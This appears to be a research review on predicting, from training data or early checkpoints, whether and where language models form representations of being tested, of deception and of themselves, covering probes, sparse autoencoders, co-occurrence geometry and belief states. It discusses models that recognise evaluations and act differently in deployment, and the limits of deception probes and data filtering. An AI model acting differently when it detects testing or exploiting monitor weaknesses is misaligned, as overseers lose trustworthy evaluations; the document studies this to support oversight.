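# Predicting safety-relevant representations before or early in training

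## What would count as predicting a representation?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody programs concepts such as honesty or being tested into it, yet researchers keep finding patterns of activity inside trained models that go along with such concepts. The question is whether anyone could have predicted, from the training data or the first stretch of training, that those patterns would form and in which part of the network. Much of the interest is in three concepts that bear on safety: the model's own situation (especially whether it is being tested), deception, and the model itself.

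Such forecasts would be useful because developers test models before release and assume they will behave the same way afterwards. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model able to recognise a test could pass it and then act differently in use, so it is important to know in advance when that ability will appear. With a good forecast, a developer could change the training data or put a monitor at the right layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that where a capability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, tests of a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. There is a separate dispute about whether forecasting is a better use of effort than inspecting trained models.

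### Training and activations

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks training down into an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The weights start out random. The network receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. The objective turns the error into a single number, the loss. The learning rule then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats over trillions of tokens in a long first stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with selected examples (fine-tuning) and with rewards (reinforcement learning). Along the way, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

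Every part of this procedure can be observed, and anyone with access to a run can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues think prediction is still difficult because the way the parts interact is very hard to work out.

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a prompt into an output, and they differ with every prompt. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to its values. If we treat the list as the coordinates of a point, each layer has an activation space, and every token of every prompt is a point in that space.

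A representation is a pattern in this activity that carries information about something, such as whether a prompt is a test. A feature is one component of such a pattern. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space and assume that the further a point lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that fails for some concepts, including some that lie along curved surfaces.

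### Three ways of looking inside

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations *h* at one layer for a few hundred labeled prompts, such as true and false statements, and fit a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for the true ones and low for the false. They then test the probe on new statements. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score is evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the label, such as the length of the statement. One safeguard, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels and count only how much better the real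 probe does.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them, with a penalty for using many. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. The method can find concepts that nobody thought to label, which is useful to a forecaster whose own list will have gaps. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and training from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. Feature directions drift over the course of training, so a probe from one checkpoint works less well at another. To compare checkpoints, researchers use a variant called a crosscoder, which they fit to several checkpoints at once.

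In a steering experiment, the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction to the running model's activations and watches whether the output changes. Ablation is the opposite operation, in which the experimenter removes the direction. If steering changes the output consistently, that is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, although the added vector may act through pathways that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

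### Decodable, used, expressed

These tools support different claims, and it is easy to slide from one claim to another. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a published truth probe and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it had to reply True or False. With a sparse autoencoder they split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features, then ranked these twice: by how closely each lines up with the probe's direction, and by how much the model's answer responds to a small change in it. The two top-hundred lists had only twelve features in common. (Chance would give fewer than one, so the lists are related, just not closely.)

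They then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared set.

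This result comes from one model and one probe. The gap also narrows, to about 12% against 8.5%, when the rankings come from one half of the statements and the test uses the other half. The comparison also favors the shared features, because the experimenters picked them partly for their influence on the answer. Even with these limits, the result shows that a probe can decode truth while much of what it reads from has little effect on the model's answer.

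A model's behaviour may not reveal what it represents. Before any ablation, the model gave the factually right answer to 40% of the statements, slightly worse than a coin toss. That score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked information about the truth or had it and often answered against it. Similarly, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) decoded evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, in six models that rarely mentioned it.

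The mismatch can also go the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In their middle layers, the patches that contain objects influence the answer, although a probe can barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe can easily read the count from those patches, but they no longer influence the answer. So a forecast that a representation will be "at layer 12" is incomplete unless it specifies whether a probe will find the representation there or the network will use it there.

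Some philosophers would reserve the word "representation" for more than decodable information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from Harding, under which the activations must carry the information and the system must use it for its task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists a third requirement, that the state can misrepresent its object. This requirement suggests an experiment. If a model represents being tested in this full sense, an ordinary request that looks like an exam should activate the representation by mistake, and the model should then behave as it does in exams.

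### The three target concepts

Situational awareness is a model's information about what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that information. Berglund and colleagues define it by three conditions: the model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it; it can recognise which of these stages it is in; and this knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself. They illustrate the third condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine but doesn't take it, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. A quiz can test the first condition. For the second, a probe should distinguish tests from ordinary use on kinds of prompt it wasn't trained on. For the third, the model has to change its behaviour in response to a fact about "models of this type" without a reminder that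 it is one.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This excludes mistakes, invented facts, and statements the model knows are false but makes without trying to mislead anyone.

A model can know what lying means. Researchers can test this by asking it for a definition or by looking for a feature that is active wherever a text discusses lies. The model may also recognise lies in text that someone else wrote, which a probe on labelled transcripts would test. Neither result shows that the model represents its own intent to mislead. Showing that would require an internal pattern that is present when the model produces a statement intended to mislead and absent when it produces the same words without that intent.

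The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) come close to this design. They compare the same sentence about the blue whale under an instruction to pretend to be honest and under an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The words stay constant, but the instruction varies along with the supposed intent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control in which the response makes no relevant claim, so there is no lie to detect, and probes for deceptive instructions still distinguish the two instructions. Smith and colleagues also doubt that playing a deceptive character on request counts as strategic deception. They would check whether the behaviour changes with the target's beliefs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably executing a learned response, and would presumably carry on whatever Alice believed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a criterion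 that is easier to apply, whether a statement contradicts the model's own internal representations. This criterion identifies lying but does not establish its purpose.

A self-model is a model's representation of its own character, abilities or internal states. Self-models are hard to test for because a language model has trained on a lot of text about language models, and can describe itself by describing language models in general. A test must therefore check whether the model can predict or report on itself better than it can on another model, or better than an outside observer can on it. The evidence that Barez and colleagues collect is mixed. When experimenters inserted a concept into a model's activations, the model could sometimes detect that something was there. But Song and colleagues found that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that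 controls how random their output is) than another model's.

### What a forecast has to say, and from what

A forecast about any of these concepts can answer four questions, and a forecaster may do well on one and badly on the next.

1. Will the representation form at all? The answer needs a measure and a threshold that the forecaster fixes beforehand, for instance an AUROC of 0.9 on unfamiliar prompts.
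2. When? The emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the measure passes the threshold.
3. At which layer, and in what direction or shape?
4. Will behaviour depend on it? Only an intervention such as steering or ablation can settle this.

For the third question, one can hope to forecast a concept's geometry before training, meaning whether it will lie along a line or a curve and which other concepts will lie near it. It makes little sense to forecast the concept's direction as a list of numbers. The residual stream has no preferred coordinate axes, so two runs of the same recipe from different random starts can put the same concept in different directions.

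A correct prediction is more impressive when the forecaster had less information. The hardest case is predicting from the training recipe alone, including the data and architecture. It is easier to train smaller models first and extrapolate from them. With this aim, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on statements such as "the Pangolin chatbot answers in German", then asked them to reply as Pangolin without mentioning German. Larger models did better, provided that the training set contained many paraphrases of each statement. Such a trend doesn't help predict a concept that is absent from all the small models but present in the large one. Forecasters can also use early checkpoints from the large model's own training run, which provide the most information but leave the least time to act on it.

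In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues used small models and early checkpoints to forecast whether a model would memorise particular passages of its training text. Barez and colleagues report that Biderman's team cared more about misses than false alarms. A miss means paying for a full model that leaks the passage, which is worse than wasting a cheap trial run on a false alarm.

A forecaster must not see the finished model, but much of the evidence on early warning depends on it. Typically, researchers find a mechanism in a trained network, design a measure for it, and apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training, where it rises before the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all demonstrations of this kind are retrospective. Finding a structure afterwards, detecting it while it forms and forecasting it are three different achievements, even when the graphs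 look alike.

### Why a forecast needs a baseline

Suppose a theory says that ten concepts will form, and nine do. That is worth little if nearly everything on such lists forms anyway. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, makes the comparison exact. For each concept, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the representation formed, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *N* concepts:

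Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

A forecaster with no theory, who knows only that about nine in ten such concepts form, would say 90% each time. For each of the nine that form, the error is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. For the one that doesn't, the error is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. The squares add up to 0.90, an average of 0.09 over the ten concepts, so a theory has to score below 0.09 to add anything. A theory that gives 95% to the nine and 30% to the other one scores about 0.011, a clear improvement. A theory that gives 99% to all ten scores about 0.098, which is worse than the forecaster with no theory, even though it was right about nine of them.

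The result in this example depends on the one concept that failed to form, so a lucky guess would look like insight. A fair test therefore needs more than ten concepts, including many that may well not form, and the base rate has to come from earlier models rather than from the run being predicted.

The other questions need baselines as well. The obvious baseline for timing is that the concept will appear when it did in the last comparable model. For location, the baseline is halfway up the model's layers, which is harder to beat than it sounds. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Long and colleagues in which probes for a model's True or False answer did best around layer 14 in a Llama model with 32 layers, and around layer 21 in a Gemma model with 42.

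## Can training data reveal the geometry of a representation in advance?

The training text exists before the model does, so a forecaster can study it in advance. For some groups of words, such as the months of the year, the forecaster can calculate the shape that the words' representations will form just from counts of which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked out this theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* for words that lie along a continuum, including months, years and places.

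Other researchers had already found that trained models represent months in a circle and years along a curve. So the theory mostly explains earlier findings, although it also makes a few predictions that nobody had checked. It is a small piece of the general theory of deep learning that Simon and colleagues hope for.

### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts with a much simpler model than a transformer. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word a single vector (a fixed list of numbers), which it learns entirely from which words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* within a few words of each other, and P_i the overall frequency of word *i*. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would be about P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* records how far the real figure departs from this:

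M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they appear together twice that often, and −2 if they never do. It is close to pointwise mutual information, log(P_ij / P_i P_j), a standard measure of word association.

In earlier work from 2025, Karkada and others showed that training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing vectors so that the dot product of words *i* and *j* comes as close as possible to M*_ij. The match can't be perfect, because there are far more words than there are numbers in each vector. The best compromise comes from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales: M*φ = λφ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Added together, the eigenvectors rebuild the whole matrix:

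M*_ij = Σ λ_μ φ_μ(i) φ_μ(j), summed over all eigenvectors μ

Each eigenvector φ_μ is a pattern in how words co-occur. For example, one might be positive for winter words and negative for summer words. The eigenvalue λ_μ measures how much of the matrix that pattern accounts for. A model with *d* numbers per word keeps the *d* strongest patterns, and coordinate μ of word *i* is √|λ_μ| × φ_μ(i).

Anyone with the corpus can therefore calculate the vectors without training anything. Finding the eigenvectors usually takes a computer, and the result is hard to interpret. But if the counts have a symmetry, the eigenvectors can be worked out by hand.

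### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February have the same entry as November and December. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount doesn't change the entry.

Number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(s) for the entry of two months that are *s* months apart. Now take a wave that rises and falls *k* times a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) at month *j*. To multiply this wave by the matrix, go to each month *i* and add up the wave's values at all twelve months, weighting each by C of its distance from *i*. The month *s* places before *i* and the month *s* places after it have the same weight, and cos(θ + δ) + cos(θ − δ) = 2 cos θ cos δ. So each such pair contributes a multiple of the wave's own value at *i*. The total is the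 original wave times a constant:

λ_k = Σ C(s) cos(2πks/12), summed over all twelve shifts *s*

The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and by the same argument so is the sine wave, with the same constant. Each month gets two coordinates, *a* cos θ and *a* sin θ, which place it on a circle of radius *a*. For *k* = 1 the months go round the circle once in calendar order, and for *k* = 2 they go round twice in a separate plane, so January and July land on the same point.

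The sizes of the circles depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with distance. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the decline is close to exponential. They place the year on a scale from −1 to 1 with the ends joined, so that opposite months are a distance of 1 apart. A width σ = 1 then means that the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year, before one adds the contributions from the years before and after. If many words are spread around the year, the circle that goes round *n* times has amplitude

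a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

There is also an exact formula for twelve words. For σ = 1 the two give:

| Times round per year | Amplitude, many words | Amplitude, twelve months | Share of variance, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 9% |

The first circle is the largest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a plain ring. The third direction adds one of the second circle's two dimensions, which bends the ring into a saddle that researchers call a Pringle. Faster waves are weaker because they take opposite values at nearby months, which have similar weights, so the contributions mostly cancel.

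Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve made of waves with non-integer frequencies. Waves can add up to a straight scale such as the date, so a linear probe should be able to read the year from a word's vector, and its squared error should be roughly inversely proportional to the number of components it uses. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this prediction on vectors for the years 1900 to 2020.

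### How well the predictions match

The main comparisons used word embeddings from English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 2.7 billion tokens of text, and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Gemma's vectors came from the residual stream at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The estimate of σ came from the word counts, not the vectors. Both models had the predicted ring of months and curve of years.

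The match with the Wikipedia embeddings tests only whether the counts have the assumed symmetry and exponential shape, because Karkada and colleagues obtained those embeddings by computing the eigenvectors of M*. The claim that training finds these eigenvectors rests on the 2025 result. Gemma is a better test because it is a transformer trained to predict the next token. The theory was not derived for such a model, but it still predicted the shapes correctly.

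The theory did not get everything right. Its formulas predict the relative sizes of the circles but usually miss their absolute scale, partly because the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simple version of the theory assumes it has no negative ones. The two world wars put kinks in the curve of years because Wikipedia has so much text about them. For the map of US states in Gemma, the researchers left out the strongest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others. Someone forecasting from word counts alone would not have known to leave it out.

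### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

The months still form a circle after their co-occurrences with each other are removed, at least when the vectors are much shorter than the vocabulary, so the circle doesn't come only from how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the matrix M*. They set the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if the two words appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the erased entries.

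The explanation is that many other words also vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in it. Here it is the time of year *t*. Each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time t_i, and its frequency at time *t* is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

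where *g* is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Suppose that two words depend on each other only through the season. Averaging over the year then gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap between t_i and t_j. So the translation symmetry, which was an assumption before, follows from the latent variable.

This also explains the robustness. With *N* seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to *N*, but erasing the co-occurrences between months changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large *N* is. When *N* is large, the pattern barely changes, and the months' positions can be recovered from their co-occurrences with other words.

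The researchers checked this with a small matrix of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. With the month pairs again erased, the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. In a larger version, the error shrank with the square root of the number of non-month words, and seasonal words reduced it more than random ones.

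This matters for anyone who hopes to keep a concept out of a model by filtering its training data. If a developer deletes every document that discusses tests of AI systems, a model could still learn to tell exams from ordinary requests, because other features of the text may differ between them, such as answer options or talk of grades. The months result suggests, but does not show, that deleting explicit mentions of a safety-relevant concept may leave its representation in place. The experiment erased links among twelve words but kept all their links to the rest of the vocabulary, so it removed far less than a filter would. It also did not retrain a language model. Deleting real text has produced some supporting evidence. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Chiang and others removed all sentences containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" and found that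 embeddings still completed the analogy. However, filtering could succeed if the remaining text doesn't vary with the latent variable, because a model then couldn't rebuild the pattern, as the number words illustrate.

### Other symmetries

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory from movement along a circle or a line to symmetry groups in general. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all the rotations of a sphere. They prove that if applying any transformation in the group to both words of a pair leaves their entry in M* unchanged, the words' coordinates must come from the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the transformations, and are unrelated to representations in a neural network. For the months they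 are the sine and cosine waves, so the earlier result is a special case.

The new cases are musical chords and stars. The 24 major and minor chords have a symmetry that combines transposition, which shifts a chord up or down, with inversion, which turns major into minor. The theory predicts that the chords lie on two interleaved circles of equal size, and the largest pair of coordinates arranges them in the circle of fifths from music theory. For stars, the symmetry group is the rotations of a sphere, and the coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere's surface.

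Storan and colleagues scored the match between predicted and actual positions by aligning them with a rotation and averaging the cosine between each pair, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. They then repeated the calculation with shuffled labels.

| Items | Where the positions came from | Average cosine | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Counts in 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
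| Chords | Counts in 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords | ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Stars and constellations | Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Stars and constellations | Counts in four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |

These figures are high, but not all of them measure how well the geometry can be predicted from training data. For ChordBERT, the researchers estimated the strength of each pattern from the model's own activations. For Mistral, they searched the four strongest directions in the activations for the best three-dimensional match to the stars' true positions. Both results show that the structure exists, but neither analysis started from the training text.

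The astronomy analysis does start from text, but a forecaster using it would have to know beforehand which small part of the corpus mattered. Storan and colleagues began with 24 books and kept the four in which co-occurrence followed distance in the sky. The Wikipedia sample has 130 times as many words as those four, but its correlation was only 0.01, because words like "Gemini" and "Orion" mostly mean something else there. Someone counting words in a general corpus would have found no sphere, even though the language model has one. Storan and colleagues estimate by simulation that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would give a sphere as sharp as Mistral's, and a model of that size could well have been trained on that much.

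The best candidate for a real forecast comes from the same case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already reported that language models place stars on a sphere. The theory implies that there should also be weaker, more rapidly varying harmonics beyond the sphere. Storan and colleagues looked for these in the published activations and found them in the expected order in five of seven models. The models were already trained, but the theory predicted something that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had not reported.

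### How often a fact has to appear

A forecaster might also want to predict from the data whether a representation will take a simple form, and when. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* for facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They mainly used OLMo, a family of open models whose training text and its order are public, so they could count how often "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" had appeared together by any given checkpoint.

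To measure linearity, the researchers used eight examples of each relation to fit a single linear approximation of the model's computation. For a prompt like "Miles Davis plays the", the approximation is *o* ≈ W*s* + *b*, where *s* is the activations at the musician's name in a middle layer and *o* is the final activations from which the model produces "trumpet". The model itself takes many nonlinear steps to get from *s* to *o*. The researchers then used W to edit the representation of Miles Davis to try to make the model output "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. Because the score comes from an intervention, it is evidence about what the model uses as well as what a probe could decode.

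Across the relations, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and object occurred together, and 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, relations reliably scored above 0.9 once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The OLMo thresholds did not depend on how far training had progressed, which the researchers checked using intermediate checkpoints.

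A result like this could help predict when a representation will emerge. Suppose that the pairs in some relation occur together 5,000 times on average, spread evenly over 2 trillion training tokens. With a threshold of 1,000, the linear representation should be in place after about 400 billion tokens, and a developer who knows the order of the data could calculate this before training starts. However, Merullo and colleagues found the threshold by examining trained models. It seems to depend on model size, but three models are too few to determine how. They also don't claim that frequent co-occurrence causes the linear representation, since testing that would mean retraining models on altered data.

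Models can also recall some relations without representing them linearly. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the causality score was only 44%, and each star and its constellation appeared together an average of just 21 times in the whole corpus. So a low count may predict that a linear method will fail even though the model has the information, and a safety team that relied on linear probes would be wrong to find a low count reassuring.

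The relationship also works in reverse. Merullo and colleagues used measures of linearity to estimate how often the answer to a question had appeared in the training data. Their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. This might help an outside auditor who has a model's weights but not its data. But individual estimates can be far off. When the subject was Prince Harry and the answer was "Princess Diana", the estimate was 131 occurrences and the true figure was 27,094.

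For commonsense relations, the correlation between frequency and linearity dropped to 0.42, possibly because it is unclear what to count. Passages where "researching history" appears near "historian" are only a small part of the text from which a model could learn what historians do. The problem is worse for safety-relevant concepts. "Being tested", for example, has no obvious pair of words to count.

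### Deception and being tested

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the theory to words arranged in a hierarchy, such as the WordNet database, where "dog" falls under "animal". If words co-occur less the farther apart they are in the hierarchy, the strongest directions should separate broad categories and the weaker ones finer distinctions. This held in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma uses to choose its output words. One could try the same calculation for "deception", "fraud" and "bluff", but it would predict only how a model represents deception as a topic, not whether the model represents its own intent to mislead.

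Being tested and deceiving someone are properties of a whole situation, and a situation may contain none of the words for them. M* has one row per word, so it gives each word a single position. This causes problems even for the months, because "May" is also a common verb. Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when fitting the circle for the word embeddings. In Gemma, "May" on its own stayed out of place through all the layers, but in the sentence "The month of the year is May" it moved closer to its place on the circle from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say there is not yet a theory of how the model uses context to settle a word's meaning.

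There is also no known symmetry to base a prediction on. The calculations for months and stars depend on a family of words with regular spacing, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many word families lack this spacing. Whether a prompt is a test looks more like a yes-or-no attribute. The theory covers such attributes of words, such as whether they are singular or plural. In a 2025 paper, Korchinski and others showed that a binary attribute which affects co-occurrence independently of other attributes shifts every word by the same vector, which is why "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen". Karkada and colleagues combined this with the seasonal model and found that binary and seasonal attributes occupy perpendicular directions. By analogy, being tested might shift every prompt's activations in roughly the same direction.

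*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind. When a model had to infer a hidden context, changing the context moved the representations of different stimuli in nearly parallel directions, whereas the shifts varied between stimuli when no inference took place. This makes the guess more plausible, but the researchers observed the pattern in trained models and did not derive it from training text.

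Word counts may also miss structure that comes from elsewhere. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies cases in which semantic geometry emerges during next-token training without the co-occurrences that usually explain it. A forecaster therefore can't conclude that a concept won't form just because there is no trace of it in the counts. Another approach, which doesn't depend on word counts, is to work out what a model must keep track of to predict well.

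Even where the theory works, it predicts only relative geometry, meaning which points lie near each other and what shape they form. It can predict that the months will form a circle, but the circle's orientation in activation space can still differ between training runs. A developer would therefore need to collect activations from the trained model before using the prediction to build a probe.

The theory doesn't predict which layer a representation will appear in either, because a word embedding model doesn't have a stack of layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) partly addresses this. It uses averages over the corpus to describe how a word's average representation changes from layer to layer in a transformer, and the path a model follows early in training. But averaging removes the differences between contexts,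 and a representation of being tested would have to distinguish a user's request from the same request made by an evaluator.

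## Can one deduce that a representation must form because the task requires it?

A forecaster can also start from the task instead of the word counts. If a network can't do a task well without tracking some variable, then any network that does the task well must carry information about that variable. Predicting that a trained network will carry this information requires assuming that good performance depends on the variable and that the network will perform well. A forecaster can examine the first assumption by analysing the data, and estimate how likely the second is to hold from how well comparable models perform.

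Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a tenth of the documents in a training corpus are tests, such as exam papers. At every position, a certain token has probability 0.4 in tests and 0.1 in other documents. After one such token, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the document is a test:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 0.31

| The document so far | Probability that it is a test | Probability that the token comes next |
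|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| The token once | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| The token twice | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The network only has to output the values in the last column. These values change because the probability of a test changes, so a network that outputs them correctly must carry information about the kind of document it is reading.

Each occurrence of the token multiplies the odds of a test by four, and every other token multiplies them by two thirds. A network could therefore represent the evidence as the probability of a test, as the log odds, or as counts of the two kinds of token. All three support the same predictions, but a linear probe that reads one well may read another badly.

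The variable also describes the document rather than the network, so it is far from representing "I am being tested". The network would assign the same probability while reading an exam paper for schoolchildren. To deduce that situational awareness must form, one would have to show that the network predicts better if it applies the fact to itself, and nothing in this example shows that.

### Belief-state geometry

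Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this kind of reasoning to predict a shape. Their training data came from hidden Markov models, which are simple random machines that emit tokens while moving between states that the reader can't see. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal reader, who knows how the machine works, would assign to the hidden states after reading the tokens so far. (In the invented example there are two hidden states, "test" and "other", and the machine never moves between them.)

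Let η be the current belief state and T^(x) a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a machine in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. After the reader sees *x*, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

One of their machines emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point will think the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After reading "01", they know the random digit comes next, so the odds are still even, but the digit after that must be 0. The two belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next digit and different predictions for the one after. A network that discarded this difference because it doesn't affect the next prediction would need some way to recover it one step later.

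With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. Shai and colleagues calculated the points that different token sequences lead to for a machine called Mess3, and these points form a fractal. They then trained a small transformer on text from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the triangle. The mapped points formed the fractal too, including when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the labels, the fractal collapsed to a point. The match improved across checkpoints as the model's loss fell.

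Because the shape can be derived from the machine alone, this is a forecast and not just an explanation of something already found. However, the setting makes forecasting easy because the researchers chose the machine.

A second machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. The predicted geometry appeared in all the layers of the trained transformer joined together, but not in any single layer. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues had reason to expect that the geometry might be missing from the last layer, since a network can drop distinctions there that don't affect the next token. The theory did not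 predict which earlier layers would hold it.

Solving the task perfectly does not guarantee a linear representation either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves the two-bit task perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. Experiments show that trained networks do represent them linearly, but the task doesn't imply this.

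Even the claim about information is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries everything it remembers in one internal state, and a theorem from 2001 implies that this state must contain all the past information that helps predict the future if the network is to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it might recompute some of that information when needed. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis that their results support. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) overstates their result by describing it as a proof that transformers must represent the whole future.

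The theory also may not predict a representation of the particular concept one has in mind. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same data, and the theory predicts the geometry for the smallest one. Its states are the distinctions that matter for prediction, which may not be the ones people have names for. If exam papers and textbook exercises had identical statistics, the smallest model would not distinguish between them.

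### From toy machines to language models

Natural language has so many hidden variables that nobody can write down the machine that generates it. Shai and colleagues note that its belief states would have more dimensions than a residual stream, so a model would have to compress them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a follow-up, describes one possible form of compression, using synthetic data in which several hidden variables were active at once. The transformer learned a separate belief state for each variable, in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. For ten independent yes-or-no variables, separate beliefs take only ten numbers, instead of a probability for each of the 1,024 joint states.

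Ordinary language models form belief states when predicting the prompt requires them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the experiment. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

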